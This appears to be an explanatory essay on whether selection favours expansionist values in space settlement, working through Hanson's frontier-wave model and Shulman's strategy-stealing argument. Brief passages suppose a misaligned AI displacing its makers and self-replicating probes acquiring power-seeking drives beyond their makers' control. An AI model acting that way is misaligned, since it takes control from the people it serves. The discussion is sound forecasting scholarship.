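# Selection for expansionist values, and whether AI successors would spread through space

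## What a grabby civilization is and what selection would favor

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial life and scholars who study humanity's long-term future both ask what kind of intelligent life would spread the most, if it can spread from star to star. One answer draws on evolutionary biology. If civilizations differ in how fast they settle new territory, the fastest settlers end up with most of it, whether or not their aims are good. The same applies to rival factions within a civilization. Many writers also conclude that machines probably run the civilizations that expand.

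The two claims rest on different evidence. The first follows almost arithmetically from its premises, so the dispute is about the premises. The second is a forecast about technology, and "artificial" can mean at least three things in it.

### Grabby, loud and quiet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides aliens into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they hold, and quiet ones, which don't do all three. Most quiet civilizations would presumably be small or short-lived, but one that spreads quickly without visibly changing the regions it holds would also count as quiet.

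A grabby civilization is an idealized loud civilization in a mathematical model. It expands in every direction at a steady speed until it meets another grabby civilization, and it visibly changes the territory it occupies. No civilization like ours can start inside that territory, and a grabby civilization ends only if another one displaces it.

In the model, such civilizations start at random places in space. The chance that one has started in a given region by time *t* after the big bang grows as *t* to the power *n*, because advanced life must first get through a series of unlikely evolutionary steps. The middle estimate for *n* is 6. The territories of these civilizations would usually look far larger than the full moon to anyone who could see them. Nobody on Earth sees any, which Hanson and colleagues take as evidence that the territories expand fast. A frontier moving at more than half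 the speed of light arrives soon after the first light that would reveal it, so observers have only a short time to see it coming. With these inputs, each grabby civilization gains between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before its neighbors block further expansion.

The model assumes steady, rapid expansion, so its results are not evidence that any civilization expands. The defense of this assumption is that species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to move into empty territory when they could. The selection argument relies on the model only for the rough size of an expander's territory.

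### The typical civilization and the typical owner

Suppose there are 10,000 quiet civilizations that hold one galaxy each, and one grabby civilization that holds a million. The odds are 10,000 to 1 that a randomly chosen civilization is quiet. But a randomly chosen occupied galaxy has about a 99 percent chance of belonging to the grabby civilization, which holds 1,000,000 of the 1,010,000 occupied galaxies.

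The result is not very sensitive to the numbers. At the low end of the estimated range, with 100,000 galaxies, the expander still holds 91 percent. The share of an expander with a million galaxies would fall to half only if there were a million quiet civilizations. The example also favors the quiet civilizations by giving each a whole galaxy, when the only civilization we know of holds part of one planet.

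So a survey of civilizations and a survey of territory would give opposite pictures of advanced life. Even a good argument that most civilizations will lose interest in expansion does little to change the picture based on territory. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2018) goes further, arguing that if a civilization has already filled its own galaxy and has cheap self-replicating spacecraft, the slightest preference for further expansion at any one of about 100 billion solar systems would be enough to carry it to the next galaxy. That reasoning assumes that a single solar system is free to act on its preference, which a firm central authority would prevent.

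### Selection that nobody intends

The expander in the example need not have set out to dominate anything. A selection effect occurs when some types become more common because they spread or last more than others, whether or not anyone wants that outcome. Biologists have observed this in invasive species such as cane toads. The fast movers reach the edge of the invasion, so the toads that breed there are mostly fast, and their offspring inherit the speed. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* describes this process, spatial sorting, as a spatial analogue of natural selection. According to *Living on the Edge*, a review of research on invasion fronts, longer limbs and greater endurance have increased the toads' invasion speed fourfold.

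Field observations don't show how much of such an acceleration is due to sorting. Ochocki and Miller (2017) tested this directly in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*. They ran repeated invasions of bean beetles across uniform laboratory landscapes and disrupted the sorting in some of them. After ten generations, the beetles with sorting intact had spread 8.9 percent farther than the others, and their progress varied 41 times as much between runs. Because the gain in distance was small after ten generations, the number of generations in a settlement of space would matter a good deal.

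*The Great Filter*, an early essay by the economist Robin Hanson, applies the idea to space, arguing that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered by the rest.

### Between civilizations and within one

Selection can work on whole civilizations or on the parts of one, and the two processes differ more than the shared word suggests.

Selection between civilizations means that those with more expansionist values end up with more territory. It mostly favors civilizations that expand over those that don't. Small differences among those that expand matter less, because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, not exponentially. (*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) makes the general point that exponential colonization is impossible, since every colonist takes up room.)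 If two civilizations start together and never meet, and one expands at 90 percent of the other's speed, it will hold about 73 percent as much space after a million years and still about 73 percent after a billion. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, all grabby civilizations expand at the same speed, and those that arise earliest, through luck rather than values, tend to hold the largest territories.

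Selection within a civilization means that factions, colonies or AI systems with more expansionist values come to make up a larger share of it. A small edge can be decisive. Suppose two groups leave the same star in the same direction and one is 1 percent faster. After 100,000 light-years, about the width of the Milky Way's disk, the faster group is roughly 1,000 light-years ahead and has had the first chance to settle every star on the way. If its colonies also differ slightly from one another, the fastest of them pull ahead in the same way. This process requires values that can still change or differ after departure. If a civilization permanently fixes its values before it leaves home (value lock-in), it prevents this process, and only the weaker selection between civilizations remains.

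Selection can also favor opposite traits at the two levels. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970) describes a mutant particle in the mold *Aspergillus* that suppresses the normal particle inside a cell but kills any mold that carries only the mutant. By analogy, factions that use up their surplus fighting one another could leave their civilization with less territory than a more peaceful neighbor.

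Success at the frontier also doesn't guarantee control of the territory behind it. *After the games are over*, a modeling study of invasions, found that slow dispersers can become common again once the front has passed, most reliably where fast dispersers are at a disadvantage in crowded conditions. Without that disadvantage, the outcome was less clear, and fast dispersers sometimes kept spreading. Most of a large settled region is interior, so expansionists could lead the settlement of space without ending up in control of most of it.

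### The argument in premises

With the two levels apart, the argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Values vary, between civilizations or within one.
2. Some of that variation affects how fast or how far the holders of those values expand.
3. Colonies and copies inherit the values of whoever sent them.
4. Settlers compete for space, so that what one holds another cannot have.
5. Settlement goes on long enough for differences to build up.

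If all five hold, the share of space under expansion-prone values rises over time, and their holders eventually own most of what anyone owns. It does not follow that every civilization expands, that the winners are cruel, or that they value expansion for its own sake.

The first three premises adapt Lewontin's three principles of natural selection: variation, differences in survival and reproduction, and heredity. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. It is useful here because Lewontin specifies no mechanism of inheritance. Heredity requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, which genes or culture can produce. Goals that a spacecraft copies into its successors' software would also count as inherited.

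The second premise may be the weakest of the five, though it looks obvious. Agents with very different final goals often have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and safety, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. If nearly all of them conclude that it is best to grab territory first and decide later what to do with it, they will expand at nearly the same speed despite their different values. Expanders would then fill the universe, but they could have almost any values.

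On the fourth premise, Lewontin points out that natural selection does not require scarcity. Even when two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, their proportions change if one divides faster. If one doubles every 20 minutes and the other every 30, the ratio between them doubles every hour and passes 1,000 to 1 in ten hours. Competition for space adds exclusion, because a slow civilization that could eventually have settled everything it wanted in an empty universe would find the galaxies already taken.

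The fifth premise depends on the number of generations, as the beetle example did. *Space races*, a study of how to settle the universe fast, compares two ways of traveling. Settlers who hop between neighboring stars go through many generations, so evolutionary pressure has time to work. Launching straight at distant galaxies involves few generations, and competition inside the civilization might lead to different strategies.

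*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) states similar conditions for a single wave of settlers and adds that colonies must have enough autonomy to act on their differences. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) grants that a strong central government could keep colonization slow if it kept everyone's goals and habits nearly the same for a million years. While the home region is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun a deviant colony. Once growth and innovation slow down, those reprisals get harder, and colonists who are far enough away and moving fast enough are out of reach. Hanson gives the full set of assumptions at least a 5 percent chance of describing at least 5 percent of our descendants.

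### Three meanings of "artificial"

Nothing in the five premises mentions machines. They enter through the corollary, which is plausible on one reading and open to doubt on another.

On the first reading, machines do the traveling, for mostly physical reasons. A crew needs life support, shielding, medicine and a society that holds together for thousands of years, while a probe can lie dormant, and many probes can fail without much loss. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that sending a 10-kilogram probe at 1 percent of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. A square kilometer of solar collector in space near Earth's orbit would gather that much energy in hours. At that speed a probe crosses the galactic disk in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and they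 leave out the hard part, which is making a probe that can build things on arrival. Still, a crewed ship seems unlikely to compete, and even Ivliev's cargo of genomes and embryos travels in machines.

On the second reading, machines govern. Dick, in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, proposes that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where intelligence has passed from biological beings to AI through cultural evolution. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure* argues that old societies could give way to super-AIs because such systems are likely to be feasible and fitter. Distance is a more specific reason to expect machines to govern. A probe 1,000 light-years out must wait 2,000 years for the answer to a question, so something on board has to make the decisions. This suggests that machines would be in charge at the frontier, but it does not show that they would rule at home or that they would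 have stopped following the instructions they took along.

On the third reading, the AI's goals differ from its makers' goals. This claim needs separate support, because an AI could run every probe and every colony and still carry out what its makers wanted. Goals that differ from the makers' also need not be expansionist. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the drive to seize resources and dominate rivals is typical of systems that evolved through natural selection, whereas people select AI for being useful. It also argues that humanlike reasoning does not bring a humanlike desire for power. This is a good reason not to assume that AI has human ambitions, but it applies only as long as people do the selecting. Probes that copy themselves with variations and compete for stars would be under natural selection, and by the paper's reasoning they could acquire the drives that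 their ancestors lacked.

The cases that follow put pressure on different premises.

| Case | Premise it tests | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|
| A wave of settlers in which the first to arrive owns the star | 4 and 5 | How far selection goes when nobody can enforce a claim in advance |
| Settlers who expand first and enjoy the results later | 2 | Whether patience makes very different values equally fast |
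| Settlers whose values make them hesitate | 2 | Whether scruples cost enough speed for selection to weed them out |
| Two factions racing from the same planet | 4 and 5 | What rivalry does when journeys are long and generations few |
| A misaligned AI that has displaced its makers | 1 and 2 | Whether goals that the makers would reject still lead to expansion |
| An AI that serves its makers' wishes | 1 and 2 | Whether the makers' values, including any restraint, decide the outcome |
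| A world government that forbids departure | 1 and 4 | Whether one authority can keep every would-be settler at home |
| Expansion under rules carried by every probe | 1 and 3 | Whether faithful copying can stop faster variants from arising |
| Fast expansion that leaves no visible trace | None of the five | Whether successful expanders would be grabby in the full sense |

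## A settlement wave where the first to arrive owns the star (Hanson, 1998)

Some earlier selection arguments about advanced civilizations reached the opposite conclusion from Hanson's. In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive societies destroy themselves before they can settle much of the Galaxy. In 1984, the Harvard astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued that the distances between stars limit material growth, so only civilizations that lose their appetite for growth survive, and these eventually populate the whole Galaxy. Hanson quotes both arguments in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, replies that the search for aliens needs a better social theory than astronomers' intuitions, and offers an economic model of settlers at the edge of an expanding wave.

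Hanson disagrees with Sagan and Newman partly about where selection acts. Sagan and Newman had in mind selection at home, where a civilization either survives or destroys itself once it has the weapons to do so. In Hanson's account, selection acts on the colonies after they leave. A civilization could survive at home by being peaceful, and its fastest colonies could still own the frontier a thousand generations later.

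### What the model takes for granted

The wave moves in hops. A probe (a "seed" in the paper) lands at a star or another concentration of useful material and builds up an industry there. After some years, the colony launches a batch of new probes toward stars farther out. Most fail on the way, and the survivors start the next generation of colonies.

As in the general argument, selection requires that colonists' values vary and that colonies be free to act on the differences. Hanson cites 1984 simulations by the sociologist William Bainbridge in which selection appeared even over fairly small distances.

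The model then assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first probe to arrive owns it. To reserve a star, a government would need someone there before the fastest probe arrived, and the leading probes may be traveling at a large fraction of the speed of light. The model also assumes that technology is fixed, which Hanson considers plausible once settlers know the laws of physics well and have explored most of the useful designs. If technology were still improving, colonists who waited for better engines might overtake those who left early, and speed would depend on research as much as on colonizing habits.

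The first to arrive must also be able to defend the star, and the 1998 paper leaves out differences in the resources this takes. Hanson's later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to send a force across interstellar space. Long-range weapons might still destroy a colony, but the attacker wouldn't gain its resources. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) considers a war between two roughly equal galaxies, each home to a mature AI civilization, and also mostly favors the defender. If attack took fewer resources than defense, arriving first would be worth much less, and selection would favor military strength over speed.

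The model requires colonists' values to vary early in the wave, so that selection can remove the slower types. Its equations describe the frontier after that selection, which is why they give all colonists the same preferences.

### Growth and the frontier condition

The central quantity is the expected number of probes that one colony delivers to the next place and time of settlement:

**G = R / (C · A)**

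- **R** is the colony's stock of usable resources when it launches, after paying for the launch facility. It depends on how long the colony has been growing.
- **C** is the cost of one more probe. Fast or tough probes cost more.
- **A** is the number of probes that a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the trip. It rises with distance and falls with toughness.

R divided by C is the number of probes launched. Dividing that by A gives the number that arrive. A colony that launches 1,000 probes over a distance at which one in 500 survives has a G of 2.

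Two more quantities describe the movement of the wave. The distance from one colony to the next is *x*. The time between one landing and the next is *T*, which includes the stay at the star, the flight and any delay in stopping. A lineage of colonies therefore advances at an average speed of *x/T*, which is always lower than the speed of its probes because the lineage stands still while each colony grows. The frontier belongs to whoever solves this problem:

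**make *x/T* as large as possible, subject to G ≥ 1**

The constraint rules out lineages that move quickly but die out. If G stays below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before.

A stable frontier can't have a G above 1 either. Suppose each colony at the edge has two surviving offspring. Some colony could then advance faster by launching a little earlier or aiming a little farther, at the expense of having fewer survivors. As long as its G stayed at 1 or more, its descendants would last and pull ahead. Eventually there would be enough of them to take the stars that the old leaders were aiming for, and they would replace those leaders at the edge. This can repeat while there is surplus growth to trade for speed, so it stops only when G has fallen to exactly 1.

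On average, then, one probe per colony succeeds, whether the colony launches ten or ten trillion. Hanson's later chapter compares this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up to scatter its own. The average is exactly one only for a flat front, far from where the wave began. A visibly curved front has a growing surface to cover, so its colonies stay a little longer and send slightly slower probes so that more of them survive.

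### A worked example

This example applies the model's calculation to invented numbers. Suppose the chance of surviving a flight of *x* light-years is e^(−*x*/10), so that about 63 percent of the remaining probes fail in every 10 light-years. All probes fly at half the speed of light. A colony that waits 100 years at its star can launch 10 probes. If it waits 200 years, it can launch 1,000, but if it waits 1,000 years, it can launch only 2,000, because the easily used material has run out.

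Each colony sends its probes to the distance at which an average of one survives. For 1,000 probes, that distance is 69 light-years, where each probe has a one in 1,000 chance of surviving.

| Stay at each star | Probes launched | Distance covered | Flight time | Time per generation | Frontier speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10 | 23 light-years | 46 years | 146 years | 0.16c |
| 200 years | 1,000 | 69 light-years | 138 years | 338 years | 0.20c |
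| 1,000 years | 2,000 | 76 light-years | 152 years | 1,152 years | 0.07c |

Colonies that leave after 200 years win. They would cross the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way's disk in about 490,000 years, compared with 630,000 for those that leave after 100 years and 1.5 million for those that stay for 1,000. The colonists' motives don't affect the result. Those who leave after 100 years may care only about the frontier, but they still lose it to colonies that wait to build more probes. A colony that leaves in year 200 for religious reasons does as well as one that calculated the best time to leave.

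The same numbers show why G settles at 1. If the 200-year colonies aimed for 60 light-years, about 2.5 probes would survive from each batch, and one colony would have almost 9,000 descendants in the tenth generation. But those descendants would be 54 light-years behind the leaders, among stars that already had owners. If the colonies aimed for 80 light-years, they would advance faster, at 0.22c, but on average only one batch in three would produce a survivor, so the lineage would soon end.

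The average is one successor per colony, but the number varies a lot by chance. If probes fail independently, about 37 percent of the 200-year colonies have no successor, and about 26 percent have two or more.

### When to leave and how tough to build

In this example, 200 years is the best time to launch because growth is assumed to slow sharply after that. Waiting another year lets the colony launch more probes and so reach farther, but it also delays the launch by a year. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only while the colony's launching capacity grows by more than about 3.5 percent a year. It grows by an average of 4.6 percent a year between years 100 and 200, and by less than 0.1 percent a year after that.

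More generally, Hanson finds that if probes face a constant risk per light-year, colonists at the leading edge don't launch until growth at their star has begun to slow. The paper cautiously applies this to our own descendants. If the first colonists follow something like the frontier strategy, they won't leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here slows, which would reverse the long historical trend toward faster growth. This holds only if the first colonists already have the preferences that selection will later favor, or want descendants who will win the race. People with other reasons for leaving could go at any time.

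Hanson uses "hardness" to mean a probe's ability to survive dust, cosmic rays and its own breakdowns. Doubling hardness halves the risk per light-year. If that risk is constant, survival falls exponentially with distance, so doubling hardness cuts the number of probes needed for one survivor to its square root. A trip that needs a trillion ordinary probes would need only a million with twice the hardness, or a thousand with four times the hardness.

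In the example, a colony with twice-as-tough probes needs to launch only 32 of them, not 1,000, to get one across 69 light-years. It would break even if each probe took about 32 times the resources to build. If each took only twice the resources, the colony could launch 500 of them, send them 124 light-years, and raise its frontier speed from 0.20c to 0.28c. Much of the competition would therefore be in engineering, and colonists eager for conquest would lose to milder ones whose probes were better shielded.

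### Behind the frontier

Most of the settled volume is eventually far behind the edge, so the colonies that drop back matter more overall than the leaders do. At first they drop back by chance, when a probe arrives late or lands a bit short. Unlike the leaders, these colonists then face the problem that some of the stars ahead already have owners.

As crowding increases, each generation of colonists stays longer at its star before launching, accepts a wider range of stars and puts more resources into finding out which are still free. If the probes' toughness is fixed, it also sends more probes at lower speeds. When nearly all the good stars have owners, finding one of the last open ones takes more probes than it's worth, so some stars never get colonized. Colonists who remain at a star after the main launch have little reason to stay, and if the launch has used up the means of rapid growth,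 they want to leave as soon as they can.

A region that settlers passed through long ago could look empty because most of the colonists have gone and the stragglers are in a hurry. The stragglers have no obvious reason to send radio signals to Earth, and projects such as enclosing a star take too long to benefit them. Hanson uses this to explain why a 1997 survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepted less than one percent of each star's light. On this account, the Sun could be one of the stars that the wave skipped.

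The paper offers ways to test the idea. A wall of recent settlement should be visible at some distance from us, though perhaps a very great distance. Material that can support rapid growth should be scarcer near us than we would expect from physics alone, and there might be abandoned mines, launchers and wrecked probes where that material used to be. But Hanson points out that none of the known observations are puzzling if life, or powerful civilizations, hardly ever arise. An empty sky fits both explanations, so it is only weak evidence for a settlement wave.

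Later waves are a bigger difficulty. Settlers who don't care about the frontier could follow behind and live on what the first wave left. If a second wave started from the same place and moved at 79 percent of the speed of the first, it would have reached about half as much space. Hanson admits that neglecting slower waves is perhaps the paper's most serious omission. In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list post about the paper, Hanson (1999) accepts that a second wave could come, and perhaps a third and fourth, and that life would eventually fill everything in. He still claims that this could take longer than a naive calculation suggests.

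### What this shows about values

Hanson (1998) concludes that selection should make colonists at the leading edge mainly value whatever keeps them there, but the mathematics supports a narrower claim about their behavior.

In the equations, the value of landing at a star is the number of probes that will later leave it and find open stars, multiplied by the value of landing where those probes land. Nothing else about life at the colony counts toward this value, including happiness, misery, art and scientific discovery. The model therefore describes how settlers would behave if they cared only about how many descendants they had and where. It can't show that these settlers would replace settlers with other values, because it doesn't include any. That claim rests on the selection argument that comes before the equations.

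Over galactic distances, selection works strongly against even a small loss of speed. In the worked example, a 200-year colony and all its descendants spend a tenth of their resources on things that don't help them expand, such as comfort. They launch 900 probes instead of 1,000 and move 0.9 percent slower. Nobody would notice the difference over a few generations, but crossing the galactic disk takes about 1,450 generations, and by then these settlers are some 4,500 years behind. Since the first to arrive owns the star, they find nearly every star already taken.

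The preferences that the model does favor are also less greedy than the comparison to a wildfire suggests. Colonists in the wave have infinite patience with investments whose returns keep pace with the frontier. They will wait a million years for a payoff if it puts their descendants as close to the frontier then as an immediate payoff would now. Settlers with entirely different final goals could therefore compete by following the same schedule and putting off enjoying what they own.

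### Coordination in the crucial era

The 1998 model starts with a wave that is already beyond anyone's control. In a 2008 chapter, Hanson argues that whether a wave reaches that point depends on coordination during a "crucial era," which begins when competitive interstellar travel first becomes possible. Unless colonists hold one another to a common way of life throughout that era, the race begins, and nobody behind the leaders can stop it.

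The worked example shows why a home government would lose control of distant colonies. Suppose it wants to punish a colony 1,000 light-years away. At the survival rate used above, it would have to launch about 10^43 ships for one to get there without stopping. Its fleet therefore has to stop, build and relaunch along the way, as the colonists did. With the same technology, the fleet can't advance faster than the frontier, so it never catches up with a colony that keeps moving. The government can send a threat at the speed of light, but the threat would have little effect without a fleet to enforce it.

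According to the 1998 result, frontier-minded colonists would leave when growth at home slows. The same slowdown makes reprisals harder, so the settlers who are best at the race would set out just as the government's power to stop them began to fade.

Coordination could also survive within groups of related colonies. The chapter describes "threads" of such colonies, each extending from somewhere in the settled region to the front. Members of a thread keep outsiders away and avoid sending probes to the same star. Threads that did this well would slowly take over more of the front, so intense competition between threads might select for considerable cooperation within them.

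The chapter still allows that the wave could leave its interior dead and empty, like a wildfire, but adds that diverting a small amount of resources to people who stay put would fill it with life. The race selects only weakly against leaving people behind. In the worked example, a colony that kept back one percent of its resources would slow its lineage by less than 0.1 percent. If a few colonists stayed at every star, the whole region would soon be well developed, and even colonists at only a few stars could repopulate the rest a little later.

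These stay-at-homes would own most of the settled volume, because they are so hard to dislodge. Suppose two equally common types of colonist lead the wave, and one leaves people behind at one star in ten, the other at one in a hundred. The first type ends up with about 91 percent of the interior, although neither was faster. Hanson expects such habits to be fairly arbitrary, because the race selects so weakly for or against them. This weakens the link between winning the frontier and determining what most of the universe is like. It also weakens the 1998 explanation of the empty sky, which requires nearly everyone to leave.

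Hanson intends this as a forecast, not as praise or condemnation. He allows that frontier colonists could find value, nobility and happiness in hard lives, as many people living near subsistence have.

### How much would a race burn?

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models space settlement as an uncoordinated race for a commons, a resource that anyone can take from. Users tend to overuse a commons because each of them bears only part of the loss. In the paper's worked example, 999 of every 1,000 probes fail, and settlers who agreed in advance how to share the stars could manage with far fewer probes. The paper never calculates what fraction of all resources goes into the race, so it does not establish the title's suggestion that the race would destroy most of what space has to offer.

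The fraction used up could be tiny. When a reader couldn't see why settlers would destroy something like phosphorus atoms, Hanson replied in the 1999 post that settlers would use up whatever lets a new colony grow quickly. If probes grew faster on comets than on asteroids, a passing wave might take the comets and leave the asteroids. The resources left behind would be intact but useless for getting ahead. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a colony that captured all its light for 200 years and then moved on would use one fifty-millionth of the star's lifetime output.

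Settlers would burn much more if competition pushed them toward the speed of light. The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* imagines probes that gather material, copy themselves and do research without ever stopping. The fastest probe gets first access to everything ahead, but it has to throw other matter backward to bring what it gathers up to its own speed. The post concludes that a large share of the reachable universe, perhaps most, would end up as rocket exhaust. A commenter objected that going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes an extraordinary amount of energy for very little extra distance.

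The physics supports the commenter. Ignoring fuel and braking, reaching 0.999c takes about 3.5 times as much energy as reaching 0.99c, and it shortens a trip of 100,000 light-years by about 900 years, or less than one percent. Reaching 0.2c takes about four times as much energy as reaching 0.1c, but it halves the travel time. If both sides launch together, the one traveling at 0.999c still claims the star, but a 0.99c rival that launched 1,000 years earlier would get there first.

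In a wave of short hops, faster probes can slow the frontier. Suppose the 200-year colony has enough energy to launch 1,000 probes at 0.99c, and energy is the only limit. The same energy would launch 285 probes at 0.999c. Fewer probes mean shorter hops and more stops, so the frontier slows from 0.26c to 0.22c, and selection would favor the slower probes. Settlers who fly straight to distant galaxies make no such stops, and *Space races* examines the question of waste for them.

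The argument resumed in 2026 in a forum exchange, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Strategy-stealing means copying a rival's way of gaining resources while keeping one's own goals for their later use. The theoretical case for it assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. The opening poster cited Hanson's paper as a reason to doubt that this holds in space, since racers can destroy part of the prize. A respondent thought that a tiny share of resources would pay for an enormous number of probes at nearly maximal speed, so spending more would gain nothing. The opening poster then posted a language model's answer that racers would have to turn almost all nearby mass and energy into propulsion. Another participant found this not nearly quantitative enough, and pointed out that once probes are close enough to the speed of light, extra speed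 gives no meaningful advantage.

The opening poster conceded the point about speed but not the conclusion, because racers could spend their resources on more colony ships and escorts. The poster supported this with a small model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each player chooses how much of its half to spend, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to their spending. In equilibrium, each spends half of what it owns. They split the new galaxy evenly, as they could have done without spending anything, and the contest uses up a quarter of the combined wealth of the two galaxies.

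That result depends on how strongly the shares respond to spending. In the model, a player who spends twice as much as its rival gets 67 percent of the new galaxy. If diminishing returns were so steep that doubling its spending raised a player's share only from 50 to 52 percent, each player would spend about 5 percent of its holdings instead of 50. Spending on speed probably has steeply diminishing returns because of the energy needed for near-light travel, but spending on more ships may not.

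Even a player with good reason to spend half its wealth on the race needs a way to spend it in time. A star gives off energy too slowly, as the 200-year colony shows. The opening poster suggested using small black holes to convert matter directly into energy. If that works, a colony could use a large part of a star's matter in the race before the nearby targets ran out. Otherwise, most of the commons can't be burned fast enough to be used in the race.

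## Settlers who expand first and enjoy the results later (Shulman, 2012)

In the worked example of Hanson's settlement wave, colonists who spent a tenth of their resources on comfort lost nearly every star. They could have kept up by postponing that spending. In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman used this point to argue that settlers with humane values need not lose the competition to settle space.

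Shulman imagines two advanced civilizations near each other that begin to spread at about the same time in an otherwise empty reachable universe. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and their territory contains little happiness, or more misery than happiness. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts seem to have the advantage, since they can spend all their resources on expansion.

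Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they can copy the Locusts' strategy, a move known as strategy-stealing. They can behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn what they own into happy lives.

The strategy preserves a share of the frontier but doesn't enlarge it. Eudaimonians who start with half of the frontier end up with about half of the territory, and those who start with 1 percent end up with about 1 percent. Shulman considers an even split without waste about half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly. That is far better than Locusts inevitably taking almost everything.

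### What the instructions weigh

Shulman supposes that a probe's AI, star catalogs and technical knowledge might take up many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). An instruction to start producing welfare at the end might add a billionth to that data. Because engines, shielding and machinery probably weigh far more than the data, the probe might travel only one part in a trillion slower. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall 0.01 light-year behind, which is a delay of less than four days near the speed of light.

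The trillionth is a guess, but an engineering estimate is close to it. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assume a 30-gram replicator, the part of a probe that builds everything else after landing, and put the storage density of DNA at about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram. If the flight data take up ten exabytes, increasing them by a billionth adds 10 gigabytes, which at that density weigh about three trillionths as much as the replicator.

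The instruction could be short. Shulman suggests that it could simply tell the probes to obey later orders, sent out behind the frontier, so it would not need to describe a good life. A probe moving at 99 percent of the speed of light takes about ten million years longer than a light signal to cover a billion light-years. If we ignore the expansion of space, its makers could spend almost that long deciding what they want, and their orders would still arrive before the probe.

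Data describing future inhabitants would weigh more. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that one gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros, could hold roughly all the world's data at the time of their estimate plus the brain connections of everyone in Britain. But a gram is 3 percent of a 30-gram replicator's mass, which is a serious handicap in a close race. Transmitting the inhabitants later would make more sense, a possibility Hanson also mentions for frontier colonies.

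### Why it matters that reachable space is finite

If the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, the Eudaimonians have a lead of up to 10 light-years toward the stars on their own side. If space were static and full of unclaimed stars forever, Eudaimonians who expanded one part in a trillion more slowly than the Locusts would lose that lead after 10 trillion light-years of travel. The Locusts would then surround them and take everything beyond.

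The reachable universe is too small for this to happen. Space is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster, so probes can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe launched now at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 13 billion light-years away. That is less than a seven-hundredth of the distance at which the handicap would become decisive.

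A simple calculation shows how small the handicap has to be. It assumes that both civilizations launch at the same time from 10 light-years apart, that they fly straight to every star within 10 billion light-years, and that each owns the stars it reaches first. It ignores chance and the expansion of space.

| Slowdown of Eudaimonian probes | Distance lost over 10 billion light-years | Eudaimonian share of the stars |
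|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light-year | 49.96% |
| One part in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 46% |
| One part in a billion | 10 light-years | 12.5% |
| One part in 100 million | 100 light-years | 0.01% |

The conclusion depends heavily on Shulman's figure of a trillionth. If the slowdown were a thousand times greater, the Eudaimonians would get an eighth of the stars instead of half.

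Chance makes the result less fragile. Shulman points out that distances between stars, meteorite impacts and supernova radiation would all affect arrival times. If such accidents typically moved the gap between two rival arrivals by about 1,000 years either way, even a slowdown of one part in a billion would leave the Eudaimonians with 49.7 percent. They could also avoid the slowdown by spending a billionth more energy on each launch, though they would then launch a billionth fewer probes. And civilizations that start a million light-years apart can tolerate a handicap 100,000 times as large as neighbors 10 light-years apart can.

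None of this helps settlers who travel much more slowly. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, probes launched at half the speed of light could reach only about 4 billion light-years away, and one thirty-sixth as many galaxies as probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light.

### When burning resources stops paying

The Eudaimonians would also have to devote as many resources to speed as the Locusts do, and some of this could be extremely wasteful. Shulman imagines settlers dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up with the frontier, or taking apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send the leaders advice that makes them a trillionth faster for a while. Locust machines stuck behind the frontier would do such things because they have no other use for the material.

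Early on, the Eudaimonians would do some of the same. Burning a star system makes sense for them if it gains them, on average, more than one comparable system that they would not otherwise have had. At odds of one in 10 trillion, a successful rocket would have to lead to more than 10 trillion new systems, about as many as there are stars in 40 galaxies like ours. A colony with most of the reachable universe left to settle might accept those odds.

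As the universe fills up, there is less to gain from expanding faster. A colony in the last unclaimed system would have no more territory to race for, so the Eudaimonians would keep that system intact. Shulman expects them to cut back on wasteful speedups well before then. Locusts might keep burning their resources, but by that point this would no longer win them territory at the Eudaimonians' expense.

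Rivals could still waste a lot of resources in the early phase just to keep their shares, as in the earlier two-galaxy contest. Shulman's argument is therefore stronger on who ends up with the territory than on how much of it is left after the race.

### A hundred million generations or three

So far, neither civilization's values have changed. But values could change along the way, and how much selection could shape them depends on the number of generations. If settlers travel 10 light-years at a time, a lineage goes through 100 million generations in crossing a billion light-years.

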